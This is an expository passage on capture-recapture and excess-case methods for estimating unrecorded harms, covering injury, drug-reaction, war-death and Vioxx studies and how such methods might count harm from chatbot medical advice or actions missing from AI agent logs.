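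The paper puts the number of unreported injuries at 13,522. Its tables show results unadjusted for differences between workers. The researchers also ran models that allowed for sex, age and country of birth, and the results closely agreed with the unadjusted ones.

The lower figure more likely comes from an arithmetic error. The paper estimates that 22.6% of injuries went unreported among workers in precarious jobs (insecure or badly paid ones), 17.6% among a borderline group and 15.0% among everyone else. Multiplying these percentages by the recorded injuries in each group (6,275, 23,179 and 53,495) gives exactly 13,522. But the percentages are shares of all injuries, including the unrecorded ones. In the largest group, the 53,495 recorded injuries are 85% of the total, so the total is about 62,900 and about 9,400 are missing, whereas 15% of 53,495 is about 8,000. Using the total injuries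 for all three groups gives about 16,200 unreported injuries.

A closely related study supports the higher figure. Orellana, Kreshpaj and colleagues (2021), in *Organisational factors and under-reporting of occupational injuries in Sweden*, used the same two sources but limited private employers to those with at least 50 staff. They estimated 98,493 injuries, with about 15,000 on neither list and 73% in the register. Adjusting for the make-up of the workforce again made little difference. The supplement (Orellana, 2021) gives 29,243 health-sector injuries without a hospital visit before adjustment and 29,298 after.

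*Trends in reported occupational injuries due to accidents among native-born Swedes* quotes the 73% as the share of Sweden's work injuries in the register in 2013, without mentioning that the estimate left out small private firms, which tend to report less.

### Kidney injuries from medicines in France

Two French hospitals have used the method to measure how many drug reactions reach the national drug-safety database. Both studied acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that many common medicines can cause. French law requires health professionals to report such reactions.

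For *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* (2021), Rolland, Garnier and colleagues searched the administrative records of the hospital in Angers for diagnosis codes that indicated kidney injury. Specialists then read the notes for each stay to confirm the injury and decide whether a drug was a likely cause. For the second list, the researchers took the reports that the hospital had sent to the safety database and checked them against the same definition of kidney injury.

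In their Amiens study, *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency*, Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022) built their hospital list from administrative data and patients' electronic records. A pharmacologist scored each suspected drug on a ten-question scale, and the researchers counted any case with a score above zero, including those where the drug was only a possible cause.

| | Angers, 2017 and 2018 | Amiens, January to June 2019 |
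|---|---|---|
| Cases on the hospital list | 460 | 445 |
| Cases in the safety database | 67 | 36 |
| Cases on both | 59 | 27 |
| Different cases found | 468 | 454 |
| Estimated total, with 95% interval | 521 (480 to 563) | 593 (485 to 702) |
| Reporting fraction of the safety database | 12.9% | 6.1% |

The Angers study used Chapman's formula and the Amiens study used the plain one, but Chapman's would have lowered the Amiens total only to 588. Both reporting fractions are within the range of the older studies, whose median was 6%. The fraction also varied within the Amiens hospital, where the database held 10.5% of the injuries that began before admission but only 3.0% of those that began in hospital.

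The totals are harder to reconcile. Angers has around 100,000 admissions a year, so 521 cases in two years is fewer than three per 1,000 admissions. Amiens admitted about 60,000 patients in 2019, so 593 cases in six months is about 20 per 1,000. Some of this gap may come from how each hospital counts admissions, and some from Amiens accepting possible causes. Rey and colleagues also think that relying on diagnosis codes made Angers miss cases. Capture-recapture can't fully correct for missed cases if the cases nobody coded were also the ones nobody reported. Neither study's interval allows for this.

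### What has to be true

Every entry on both lists has to be a real case under the same definition. A false entry on one list usually has no match on the other, so it makes the estimate too high. The Angers researchers rejected 24 of the 91 reports from the safety database, mostly because the patient's kidney injury didn't meet the definition. If they had kept all 91, Chapman's formula would have given about 706 cases instead of 521.

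Applying a strict definition to only one list also raises the estimate. Durusoy and Karababa (2010), in *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey*, compared laboratory results with the cases that doctors had notified to the health authority. For syphilis, 201 laboratory cases met the World Health Organization's criteria, doctors had notified 86 cases, and 52 were on both lists, which gives an estimate of 331 cases. Another 16 notified patients had positive laboratory results that did not meet the criteria. Adding those 16 to the laboratory list raised the overlap to 68 and lowered the estimate to 274.

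The lists also have to cover the same population over the same period. If a case could have appeared on only one list, the formula counts it as missed by the other, and the estimate is again too high. The laboratories in Izmir tested dialysis patients every two months and kept finding hepatitis C, though some of these patients had probably been infected for years. Durusoy and Karababa removed 514 dialysis and gastroenterology patients, none of whom doctors had reported that year, and estimated 2,081 cases. With those patients included, the estimate would have been about 2,690.

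Records have to be matched correctly across the two lists. Missing a true match makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high, while matching two different people makes the estimate too low.

On at least one of the two lists, every case should have the same chance of being included. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, of which 200 are severe, and each list catches 80% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Each list then has 240 cases, 136 are on both, and the formula gives 424 instead of 1,000. The estimate is too low because both lists catch most of the severe cases and miss most of the mild ones. If one list caught mainly severe cases and the other mainly mild ones, the estimate would be too high. If list A were a random sample of all cases, selection in list B would not bias the estimate.

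This probably affected the Amiens study. More than half of the cases in the safety database were of the most severe grade, compared with 18% of those found only in the hospital's records. If severe cases were also more likely to appear on the hospital list, the true total is above 593. Researchers can partly check for this by making a separate estimate for each level of severity and adding them up. For the injuries studied by Orellana and colleagues, that gives 98,822 instead of 98,493, so differences in severity, at least as measured by hospital visits, barely changed the estimate.

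Finally, the lists have to be independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. If doctors who report a reaction are also more careful to code it, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. If people who report to one place think they don't need to report to the other, the estimate is too high. As Rey and colleagues point out, two lists alone can't provide a statistical test for this kind of list dependence, so independence has to be assumed. They defended the assumption by arguing that the department that supplied the hospital data doesn't usually report drug reactions. A third list allows some testing.

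### A check against a fuller count

Gjertsen and colleagues compared the method's estimate with a more complete count. Norway's labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths from work accidents on land between 2000 and 2003, and the national death register had recorded 141, with 98 on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of 246 deaths, 32 more than the 214 on the two lists combined. The researchers then searched two registers of compensation claims and found exactly 32 more deaths.

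This perfect result was partly luck. Pairing the inspectorate's list with the public compensation register gave an estimate of 265, and all four registers may have missed some deaths. The researchers had expected the lists to be dependent, because the police and the inspectorate tell each other about fatal accidents, but a test using three of the registers found no clear sign of dependence.

The Norwegian study also had unusually good conditions. Deaths are hard to overlook, and nearly every record included an 11-digit identity number. The researchers looked up the few that were missing or wrong.

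### When records can't be matched

Van Goethem, Van Den Bossche and colleagues (2021), in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*, compared 12,316 cases at the national reference laboratory with 4,822 from a smaller network of laboratories. They had no identity number, so they matched patients by date of birth, sex and postcode, but some records lacked at least one of these.

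Removing the incomplete records left 11,017 and 4,548 cases on the two lists, with 3,869 matches, and Chapman's formula gave an estimate of 12,950. Putting the incomplete records back raised the estimate by 2,400, to 15,350, although nobody had discovered any more infections. The researchers couldn't match those records, so including them added cases to both lists but no matches.

The lower figure leaves out real patients whose records were incomplete, and the higher one assumes that none of those patients was on both lists. A better estimate of all cases uses the complete records, which show that the national laboratory received 85% of the network's cases. If the same was true of the incomplete records, the total was about 12,316 ÷ 0.85, or 14,500. The 85% is plausible, because a separate survey of laboratories found that the national laboratory received 83% of cases in 2019.

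### Designing a two-list study of chatbot harm

It is unclear whether anyone has published a two-list study of harm from AI advice. The studies above concern injuries, medicines and infections. The French studies are the closest model, since they also required deciding whether a particular factor had caused an illness that can have many causes.

One possible design would use calls to a poison centre and visits to emergency departments in the same region. Both deal with people who have taken the wrong substance or the wrong dose, and both could ask about AI. The study could work like this:

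1. For one year, staff at both places ask every patient with a suspected poisoning or overdose the same question, such as "Did you get advice about this from an AI chatbot?" If the answer is yes, they ask what the patient did because of it and, with permission, save a copy of the conversation.
2. Staff record the patient's date of birth, sex and postcode, the substance and the date.
3. A panel of doctors decides which patients acted on wrong advice and became ill, using one written definition and without knowing which list each patient came from.
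4. Researchers link the two lists, treating records within seven days of each other as the same event, and check uncertain matches by hand.

In an invented example, the panel confirms 120 cases from the poison centre and 200 from the emergency departments, and 40 people are on both lists. Chapman's formula gives a total of 592, with an interval of 462 to 722. The lists contain 280 different people, so about 310 are on neither. The total is an estimate of affected people who became ill, not of excess harm.

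The table shows what would happen if the true overlap were 40 but the researchers made mistakes in linking the records.

| Linkage (invented figures) | Matches found | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 40 | 592 | 462 to 722 |
| A quarter of the matches missed | 30 | 784 | 568 to 999 |
| Half of the matches missed | 20 | 1,157 | 741 to 1,573 |
| Ten false matches added | 50 | 476 | 391 to 561 |

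Missing half of the matches roughly doubles the estimated total, and the interval then doesn't include the correct estimate of 592. Matches are easy to miss when a caller gives a nickname, or when a parent calling about a child gives their own date of birth. Researchers can correct for this if they can measure the share of matches they miss, for instance by testing their method on patients whose identity they know. If the method catches 75% of matches and finds 30, they can estimate the true overlap as 40.

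The two lists would probably not be independent. The overlap will be too large if poison centres send callers to hospital, and too small if they reassure callers who would otherwise have gone. Emergency doctors also ring poison centres for advice, as they did for the man with bromide poisoning, so his single visit would have put him on both lists. The study should therefore record who made each call and exclude calls from clinicians.

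The estimate would be too low because it would mostly miss people who have almost no chance of being on either list. A patient who is too embarrassed to mention the chatbot to a poison centre will probably not mention it in hospital either, and someone who recovers at home without calling anyone is never asked about it. The estimate would also cover only the kinds of harm that both services handle. A man who had a stroke after stopping his blood pressure tablets on a chatbot's advice would go to hospital but would have no reason to ring a poison centre.

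A single town would probably produce too few cases for a reliable estimate. With 12 people on one list, 20 on the other and four on both, Chapman's formula gives 54, with an interval from 24 to 84. The lower end is impossible, because the lists already name 28 different people. One more match would lower the estimate to 45, and one fewer would raise it to 67, so a single mistyped postcode could change the estimate by about a quarter.

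## When the lists are not independent

The two-list estimate is too low if cases missing from one list are more likely to be missing from the other. The error can be very large for lists of AI incidents taken from the news.

Suppose wrong AI advice harmed 1,000 people in a year (the figures are invented), and 100 of the cases were newsworthy because someone died, sued or did something unusual, such as eating bromide. Two databases each record 60% of the newsworthy cases and 1% of the other 900.

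| | Newsworthy cases | Other cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| In database A | 60 | 9 | 69 |
| In database B | 60 | 9 | 69 |
| In both | 36 | 0.1 | 36 |
| In neither | 16 | 882 | 898 |

The formula gives 69 × 69 ÷ 36, or about 132 cases. The interval runs from about 112 to 151, so the estimate looks precise. About half of database A's cases are also in B, which suggests that B holds half of all cases, but it holds only 7%. The estimate is roughly the number of newsworthy cases and leaves out nearly all the others.

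The lists are dependent only because some cases are much easier to find than others, which statisticians call unequal capture. Neither database contains records copied from the other.

### Why AI incident databases have this problem

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew on three large collections: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and a repository called AIAAIC. The paper describes every entry it used as based on a published news article. The three collections therefore tend to miss the same cases.

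Slow harms are especially likely to be missing from all three lists. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report.

### What a third list adds

Three lists divide the cases into seven observed groups, such as those on A and B but not C, and one unobserved group, those on none of the lists. Researchers usually analyse the groups with a log-linear model. It treats the logarithm of the expected number of cases in each group as the sum of a starting value, a term for each list, a term for each pair of lists, and a term for all three together. The terms for two or more lists are called interactions.

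Two lists interact when being on one changes the odds of being on the other. In the news example, 36 of the cases in database A are also in B and 33 are not, so the odds of being in B are about 1.1. Among the cases missing from A, 33 are in B and 898 are not, so the odds are about 0.037. The ratio of these odds is about 30, whereas it would be 1 if the lists were independent. The interaction is the logarithm of this ratio.

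With only two lists, nobody can calculate the odds ratio, because the 898 is the number they are trying to find. A third list helps because researchers can see how many of its cases are missing from both A and B. They can measure the odds ratio between A and B among the cases on C, then assume that it is the same among the cases not on C. That gives

cases on no list = (on all three × only on A × only on B × only on C) ÷ (only on A and B × only on A and C × only on B and C)

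The model has eight terms but the data supply only seven counts, so researchers have to fix one term. They usually set the highest interaction, which involves all the lists, to zero. The meaning of this identifying assumption depends on the number of lists. With two lists, it means the lists are independent. With three, it means the odds ratio between any two is the same whether or not a case is on the third. With four, it concerns ratios of odds ratios, which few people could judge from knowing how the lists were made.

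A third news database just like the first two would help only a little. About 22 cases would be on all three lists, 14 or 15 on each pair of lists but not the third, and 18 on each list alone. The formula would then give 44 missing cases and a total of about 165, but 880 cases are missing.

### Why a good fit cannot confirm the total

The three-list model reproduces all seven visible counts exactly. A model with a different three-way interaction would reproduce them just as well but could estimate 880 missing cases, or 5,000. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that, in general, models can fit the same data identically and give arbitrarily different totals.

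The main example is the number of civilians killed in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999. Four lists name 4,400 people. Three came from separate interviews with refugees by the American Bar Association (ABA), Human Rights Watch and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The fourth came from exhumations.

An earlier analysis had set the four-way interaction to zero, which gives 16,941 deaths. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues instead assumed that the ABA and Human Rights Watch lists were independent of each other. These lists have 1,528 and 685 names, with 108 on both, so the two-list formula gives

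1,528 × 685 ÷ 108 = 9,691

Both models match all 15 visible counts, but one total is 75% higher than the other. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the lower total because of how the lists were made. The two organisations worked in similar areas, and neither overtly tried to include or exclude witnesses who had already spoken to the other.

They also checked what would happen if the two lists were somewhat dependent. Human Rights Watch chose where to interview people partly based on reports of abuses, so a death on its list may have been more likely to be on the ABA's list too.

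| Assumption | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ABA and Human Rights Watch lists independent | 9,691 | 8,074 to 11,308 |
| Odds of being on the ABA list 10% lower for deaths not on the other list | 10,534 | 8,738 to 12,330 |
| Odds 30% lower | 12,942 | 10,636 to 15,249 |
| No four-way interaction | 16,941 | 5,304 to 28,579 |

Researchers often go further and drop some of the interactions between pairs of lists, because a simpler model gives a narrower interval. They choose among the models with scores such as AIC and BIC, which reward a good fit and penalise extra terms. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) shows how risky this is, using three lists of people who inject drugs in Brussels. The lists contained 306 different people, and the models' estimates ranged from 370 to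 880. The model with the best AIC and BIC gave 688, but the one that gave 880 had nearly as good an AIC. An estimate from just the fieldwork and shelter lists was 272, fewer than the number of people already known.

In simulations based on the same data, the 95% interval from the model with the best BIC contained the true number at most about 80% of the time.

### Chao's lower bound

When some cases are much harder to find than others, it may be safer to estimate a minimum. The statistician Anne Chao proposed one in 1987 that needs only the number of times each case was recorded. *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023) gives the formula as

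N = n + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

where n is the number of different cases found, f₁ is the number recorded exactly once and f₂ the number recorded exactly twice. If a helpline's records contain 200 people once, 50 twice and 20 more often, then n is 270 and the bound is 270 + 40,000 ÷ 100 = 670.

If everyone were equally likely to be recorded, we could calculate how many people were never recorded from the numbers recorded once and twice. If some people are less likely to be recorded than others, the number missing, and so the true total, can only be higher than this calculation gives.

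The formula suits repeated reports, which have no fixed maximum. It adds slightly too much when there are only a few lists and each can include a person only once. With three equally thorough lists, the added term should be a third smaller. For the three news databases, the corrected lower bound is about 144, which is valid but not much help when the real number is 1,000.

Chao's figure is a lower bound only under certain conditions:

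- Being recorded once must not make a second record less likely, or the figure may exceed the true total.
- The records must be matched correctly. If the helpline failed to match half of the 50 people recorded twice, each of those 25 would look like two people recorded once. The "lower bound" would jump from 670 to 1,545.
- There must be enough cases for chance to matter little, especially among those recorded twice.

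*Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) proposes another less ambitious target, which is to count only the cases whose chance of being recorded is above some threshold. In the news example, those could be the 100 newsworthy cases, and 132 is not a bad estimate of that number.

### Counting actions missing from AI agents' logs

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested these ideas in a case where the true total was known. Logs of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, are often incomplete. The study used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions were missing.

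In the main test, two programs replayed recorded sessions of agents at work, with 316 to 353 actions in each run. A ledger counted every action, but the estimation method used only three other records: logs from the programs sending the actions, logs from the servers receiving them, and the end state of the data after each run. During each run, Theodoro shut down both log relays at the same moment and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. On average, 6.8% of the actions were then missing from all three records.

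The method treated the two sets of logs as one list and the end state as the other. Its 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23 for technical faults, most of them around times when the laptop had gone to sleep or was running on battery. Counting all 23 as misses would lower the rate to 90%. That is probably too harsh, because 20 of the excluded runs left full records, and the interval contained the true count in 19 of those.

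When Theodoro used only the two sets of logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. The estimates were too low by 54 actions on average. An outage had erased the same actions from both sets, so they matched closely and seemed nearly complete.

The end state was useful because an outage could not erase it. It missed about two-fifths of the actions, which the agent had later undone or overwritten, but those gaps had little to do with the outages. Across all the runs, the end state showed 59.6% of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4% of the others.

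In earlier tests with simulated losses, Theodoro found several ways the method could fail without any obvious sign in the results. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the end state couldn't show, the success rate fell to 19%, but the intervals barely widened. Losing actions in blocks of 12 cut the success rate to 56% in one setting, though an interval designed for such blocks restored it to 95%. In another setting, matching records by what the action did instead of by an exact identification number lowered the success rate from 95% to 40%.

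### Why people are harder to count than actions

A different kind of record of chatbot harm would have gaps unrelated to publicity. For example, a laboratory that measures bromide in patients' blood would find people no journalist has heard of. Someone would still have to ask those patients whether they had followed a chatbot's advice, and the laboratory would find only bromide poisoning.

Cases of harm are also harder to match and confirm than actions, which can have identification numbers and be recorded in a ledger. Even two quite different lists can miss the same people if embarrassment leads them to hide their chatbot use from the compilers of both.

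Overestimating the number of missing cases also distorts the total more when a larger share of cases is missing. In Theodoro's main test, about 23 actions out of 335 were missing from every record, so doubling that number to 46 would make the total only 7% too high. In the two-database news example, 898 of the 1,000 cases are missing, so doubling that number would nearly double the total.

### Using a random sample as one of the lists

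Investigators can make two lists independent by drawing one of them as a random sample. A random sample includes famous and obscure cases at the same rate, so it doesn't matter how biased the other list is. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) calls this sample an "anchor stream".

Researchers used this design to count breast cancer recurrences among patients in Atlanta. One list came from recurrence reports to Georgia's cancer registry. For the other, staff drew a random sample of 200 patients from the registry and read their medical records, using the same rules to confirm a recurrence. They could sample at random because the registry already listed everyone who could have had a recurrence.

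A chatbot company could do something similar with its users. Suppose 100,000 users asked about medicines in a month, and doctors have confirmed 60 complaints from people who followed wrong advice and became ill. The company randomly picks 5,000 of these users, and doctors review their conversations and medical records. They find 48 cases, three of which were already among the complaints.

The calculation keeps the 60 known cases and uses the sample only to estimate how many others there are. The sample contains 4,997 people who are not among the 60, and 45 of them are cases. Applying that share to the other 99,940 users gives

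60 + 99,940 × 45 ÷ 4,997 = 960

with a 95% interval of about 705 to 1,215. Chapman's formula, which ignores the number of users and uses only the overlap of three people, gives 746, with an interval of 139 to 1,353.

The complaints add little here because they include so few of the cases. The random sample alone would also give an estimate of 960, with only a slightly wider interval. A fuller list of known cases would help more.

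The design needs a list of everyone who might have been harmed, and a company has no such list for people without accounts. Refusals to take part and very rare harms also cause problems, as they do in any random sample.

### Putting limits on the dependence

If a random sample is impossible, investigators can replace the assumption of independence with a range. For two lists,

total = cases found + odds ratio × (only on A × only on B ÷ on both)

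In the news example, the databases contain 102 different cases, and the part in brackets is about 30. An odds ratio of 1 gives 132 again, and a range from 1 to 10 gives 132 to 402. Even that range excludes the true total, because the real odds ratio is 30. The method gives a range that includes the true total only if the chosen limits include the real odds ratio.

Sun and colleagues had some reason to expect positive dependence in Brussels. One list came from fieldwork in which participants recruited people they knew, starting with a few people chosen through treatment centres or needle exchanges. The other lists came from two treatment centres and a crisis shelter. Assuming an odds ratio between 1 and 3 for each pair of lists gave an interval of 425 to 617 people. Raising the limit to 10 gave 454 to 1,284. (The lower end can rise because the two sets of limits fit the observed counts differently.)

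They also tried limiting the three-way interaction instead of setting it to zero. Letting it vary between −1 and 1 gave a range of 375 to 4,608 by one method and no upper limit by another. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy's *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) also uses limits of this kind, and lets the chance of being recorded vary with people's characteristics.

Allowing a larger range for the odds ratio adds less width to the interval when few cases are missing. In Theodoro's main test, fixing the odds ratio at 1 gave intervals that averaged 24 actions wide and contained the true count in 250 of the 277 runs. Allowing it to range from 1 to 1.5 widened the intervals to an average of 40 actions, and they contained the true count in 271 runs.

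### Counting both incidents and victims

One incident can harm many people. If a chatbot gives the same wrong dose to 50 users, a database may list this as one incident, and an estimate of missing incidents won't show how many people they involved.

Migrant deaths at sea pose the same problem, because one shipwreck can kill hundreds of people. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) estimated both numbers for 2014 to 2025. Zens and Sigman used an International Organization for Migration database that names the sources for each incident, and sorted those sources into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and other non-governmental groups, and the media.

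| | Recorded | Middle estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly incidents | 1,562 | 2,482 | 2,170 to 2,952 |
| Deaths | 25,712 | 35,521 | 31,922 to 41,413 |

One model sorts incidents into hidden types, each with its own typical number of deaths and its own chance of reaching each list. Within a type, it treats the lists as independent. The chance that at least one source reported an incident rose from a little over 60% for the smallest incidents to roughly 75% for larger ones.

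By the middle estimates, the 920 missing incidents caused about 9,800 deaths, or 11 each, compared with 16 or 17 in each recorded incident. Assuming that the missing incidents were just as deadly as the recorded ones would raise the estimated total from 35,500 deaths to about 40,900.

Zens and Sigman also explain why researchers shouldn't treat each death as a separate case. A wreck with 100 deaths would count as 100 separate discoveries, although a single report could have put all of them on a list. Large incidents would dominate the estimate, and the interval would be too narrow. The same applies to 50 users named in one lawsuit.

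The main weakness is that all four lists come from a single database. If its staff stopped looking for sources once they had confirmed a wreck, the lists would overlap too little. Too little overlap makes the total too high in the two-list formula, although Zens and Sigman expect incomplete recording of sources to make their estimate of missing incidents too low. They aim to estimate the deaths missing from this database. Anyone who made separate lists from the sources cited in the AI Incident Database would have the same problem.

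The model also needs an identifying assumption. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove that data from four lists alone can support at most two hidden types, but Zens and Sigman allow up to 100. Each incident's date and number of deaths provide extra information, so the proof doesn't apply directly. The estimates changed little under most of the alternative settings Zens and Sigman tried, but those checks can't rule out a kind of wreck that almost never reaches any of the four lists.

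### Whether to publish an estimate at all

Sceptics think researchers publish too many of these totals. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise against giving an estimate unless knowledge of the lists can justify an identifying assumption. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) describes a long-running controversy over the method, which has resurfaced in estimates of modern slavery.

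Silverman defends the method modestly in *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019), calling it "not a panacea, but part of the quest for better information". He accepts that human rights researchers usually can't control how their lists arise, and that some lists don't overlap at all. Researchers still use the method where a full count is impossible, as *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) does for deaths in Gaza.

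Defenders can also point out that people will use the recorded number if they have nothing else, which amounts to assuming that no cases are missing. In Kosovo, the estimates varied widely, but all were more than twice the 4,400 recorded deaths.

Binette and Steorts suggest testing the method on parts of the data where the answer is known. In Kosovo, for example, the OSCE list names 1,786 people. Of these, 457 are also on the ABA list, 224 on the Human Rights Watch list and 59 on both, so the two-list formula gives an estimate of 1,735, which is 3% too low. The same test on the 1,910 people on the exhumation list gives 1,728, which is 10% too low. These results suggest that the ABA and Human Rights Watch lists were close to independent, at least for deaths that were also on another list.

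The three news databases would pass this test almost as well. The third contains 69 cases, and the other two would give an estimate of about 60 for them, which is 13% too low. But the same two databases give an estimate of 132 for all 1,000 cases. The estimate for the third database's cases is close because most of them are newsworthy, and the test doesn't show how well the method counts the 880 cases that none of the databases contains.

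In Kosovo, researchers could at least support their assumption with what they knew about the interviews. AI incident databases appear to be strongly dependent on one another, but nobody has measured how strongly. An investigator who has only those databases should therefore publish the number of distinct confirmed cases as a minimum and not estimate the total.

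## Finding harm in population data without records of the advice

The methods described so far all need a record linking a case to a chatbot. Without one, an investigator can still check whether more people fell ill than expected. If a man has a stroke after stopping his tablets on a chatbot's advice, his hospital notes may not mention the chatbot, but his stroke is still included in the total number of strokes.

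excess = observed cases − cases expected without the chatbot

Health statistics usually supply the first number. The second, called the baseline, has to be estimated, because nobody can observe it.

### What people would have done instead

Suppose a chatbot wrongly reassures 1,000 people with chest pain, they all stay home, and 40 of them suffer lasting heart damage. The number of extra cases caused by the chatbot depends on what these people would have done without it.

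| What all 1,000 would otherwise have done | Cases of damage expected | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Seen a doctor | 10 | 30 |
| Used a search engine | 25 | 15 |
| Nothing | 40 | 0 |

People would have done a mixture of these. If 20% would have seen a doctor, 50% would have searched and 30% would have done nothing, the baseline is 26.5 cases and the excess is 13.5.

There is little evidence about how many people use AI instead of other sources and how many use it alongside them. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) followed 945 American households that had used ChatGPT without logging in, after OpenAI opened its search feature to all users. Their use of ChatGPT rose, but the study detected no overall fall in their use of ordinary search engines. West Health reported that more than half of recent users turned to AI before or after seeing a doctor. Many people therefore seem to add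 a chatbot to their other sources, so their baseline includes the search or doctor's visit they still made.

In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people using their normal sources, mostly search engines, chose the right level of care about as often as people using chatbots. If the same were true of real patients, chatbots could give many wrong answers about when to seek care without making the public worse off on average.

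### Gross and net harm

Population figures show only net harm, which is the harm from bad advice minus the harm that good advice prevents. If chatbots cause 500 strokes and prevent 700, the number of strokes falls by 200, although 500 people were harmed. No change in the number of strokes could mean that nobody was harmed, or that the harm and the benefit were equal.

Opposite errors can also cancel out. Medical Brief reprinted the abstract of the test in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of many emergencies. The test used 60 written cases, and the failure rate was 48% for emergencies and 35% for non-urgent cases. If a chatbot keeps one person away from the emergency department and sends another there needlessly, the number of visits stays the same. (OpenAI told Axios that its latest GPT-5 models refer nearly 99% of emergencies correctly.)

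Even a large randomised experiment may not show whether AI advice does more good than harm. *Directional AI Advice* reports an experiment at a Chinese hospital, covering more than 10,000 visits, in which some patients were randomly offered a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot usually warned about the risks of medicines but recommended tests freely. The offer cut the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had tests by 2.7 points, from 23%.

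Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. If the offer affected only those users, the effect on them was 4.6 ÷ 0.17, or about 27 points, for prescriptions and 16 points for tests. The researchers did not judge whether patients were better off, because some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary and others good care.

### How researchers estimated the harm from Vioxx

Merck withdrew rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller used for arthritis, in September 2004 because of heart risks. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) studied about 1.4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian healthcare organisation, who had taken rofecoxib or a related painkiller between 1999 and 2001. Kaiser had computer records of both their prescriptions and their hospital admissions.

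The researchers found 8,143 cases of serious heart disease, meaning a heart attack that required admission or a sudden cardiac death. They matched each case with four controls, patients of the same age and sex from the same region who had not had such an event by the date of the case's event. If rofecoxib were harmless, its use should have been about as common among cases as among controls.

At the time of the event, 68 cases and 196 controls were taking rofecoxib. Another 4,658 cases and 18,720 controls had taken none of these painkillers for more than 60 days. The odds ratio is

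(68 ÷ 4,658) ÷ (196 ÷ 18,720) = 1.39

An odds ratio from this design can be read as a relative risk, so 1.39 means a 39% higher risk. Adjusting for differences in the patients' health lowered it to 1.34, with a confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.82. Relative to celecoxib, a rival drug, the adjusted ratio was 1.47 for standard doses of rofecoxib and 3.58 for high doses. The high-dose figure was based on only ten cases and eight controls taking that dose, and its interval ran from 1.27 to 10.11.

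The paper also estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease in the United States. This estimate did not use the Californian ratios. It combined three other inputs:

- Pharmacies had dispensed 106.7 million prescriptions, 17.6% of them for high doses.
- In two Merck trials, the relative risk of a heart attack was 2 for the standard dose and 5 for the high dose.
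- Without the drug, similar patients had 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years. (One person taking a drug for a year is one person-year.)

For each dose, the calculation is

excess = person-years × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

The published totals are consistent with each prescription lasting about 25 days. That gives 7.3 million person-years, 6.0 million at the standard dose and 1.3 million at the high dose. At the lower background rate, the standard dose accounts for about 47,500 excess cases and the high dose for about 40,500, a total of 88,000. The total at the higher background rate is about 138,000.

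The published range reflects only the two background rates, not the uncertainty about the relative risks. A later British study, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, found a much smaller relative risk of 1.18 for major cardiovascular events. The table shows how the American total changes if only the relative risks change.

| Source of the relative risks | Compared with | Standard dose | High dose | Excess US cases |
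|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's trials | Placebo (standard dose) or naproxen (high dose) | 2 | 5 | 88,000 to 138,000 |
| Californian study | Taking celecoxib | 1.47 | 3.58 | 49,000 to 76,000 |
| Californian study | No recent use of these painkillers | 1.23 | 3.00 | 31,000 to 49,000 |
| British study | Past use of rofecoxib | 1.18 | 1.18 | 10,000 to 16,000 |

The estimate in the last row is especially rough because the British study counted a different set of events. The total varies about ninefold, partly because each study compared rofecoxib with something different. Some researchers thought naproxen, another painkiller, might protect the heart, which would have made rofecoxib look more harmful than it was when the two were compared. Graham and colleagues found no sign of such protection.

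### What is missing for chatbots

Most of these inputs have no good equivalent for chatbots.

| Input | For rofecoxib | For wrong chatbot advice |
|---|---|---|
| Who was exposed, and when | Prescriptions linked to hospital records | Company logs, which hospitals can't see |
| Amount of exposure | Number and strength of prescriptions | Number of health messages, but not how many answers were wrong |
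| Relative risk | Trials and studies of patients | No known estimate |
| Type of harm | Mainly heart attacks | Almost any illness or injury |
| Background rate | Studies of similar patients | Health statistics, if users resemble other people |

The relative risk is the hardest figure to obtain because researchers can't ethically give sick people dangerous advice deliberately. Merck could ethically run trials of rofecoxib because it hoped the drug would help patients.

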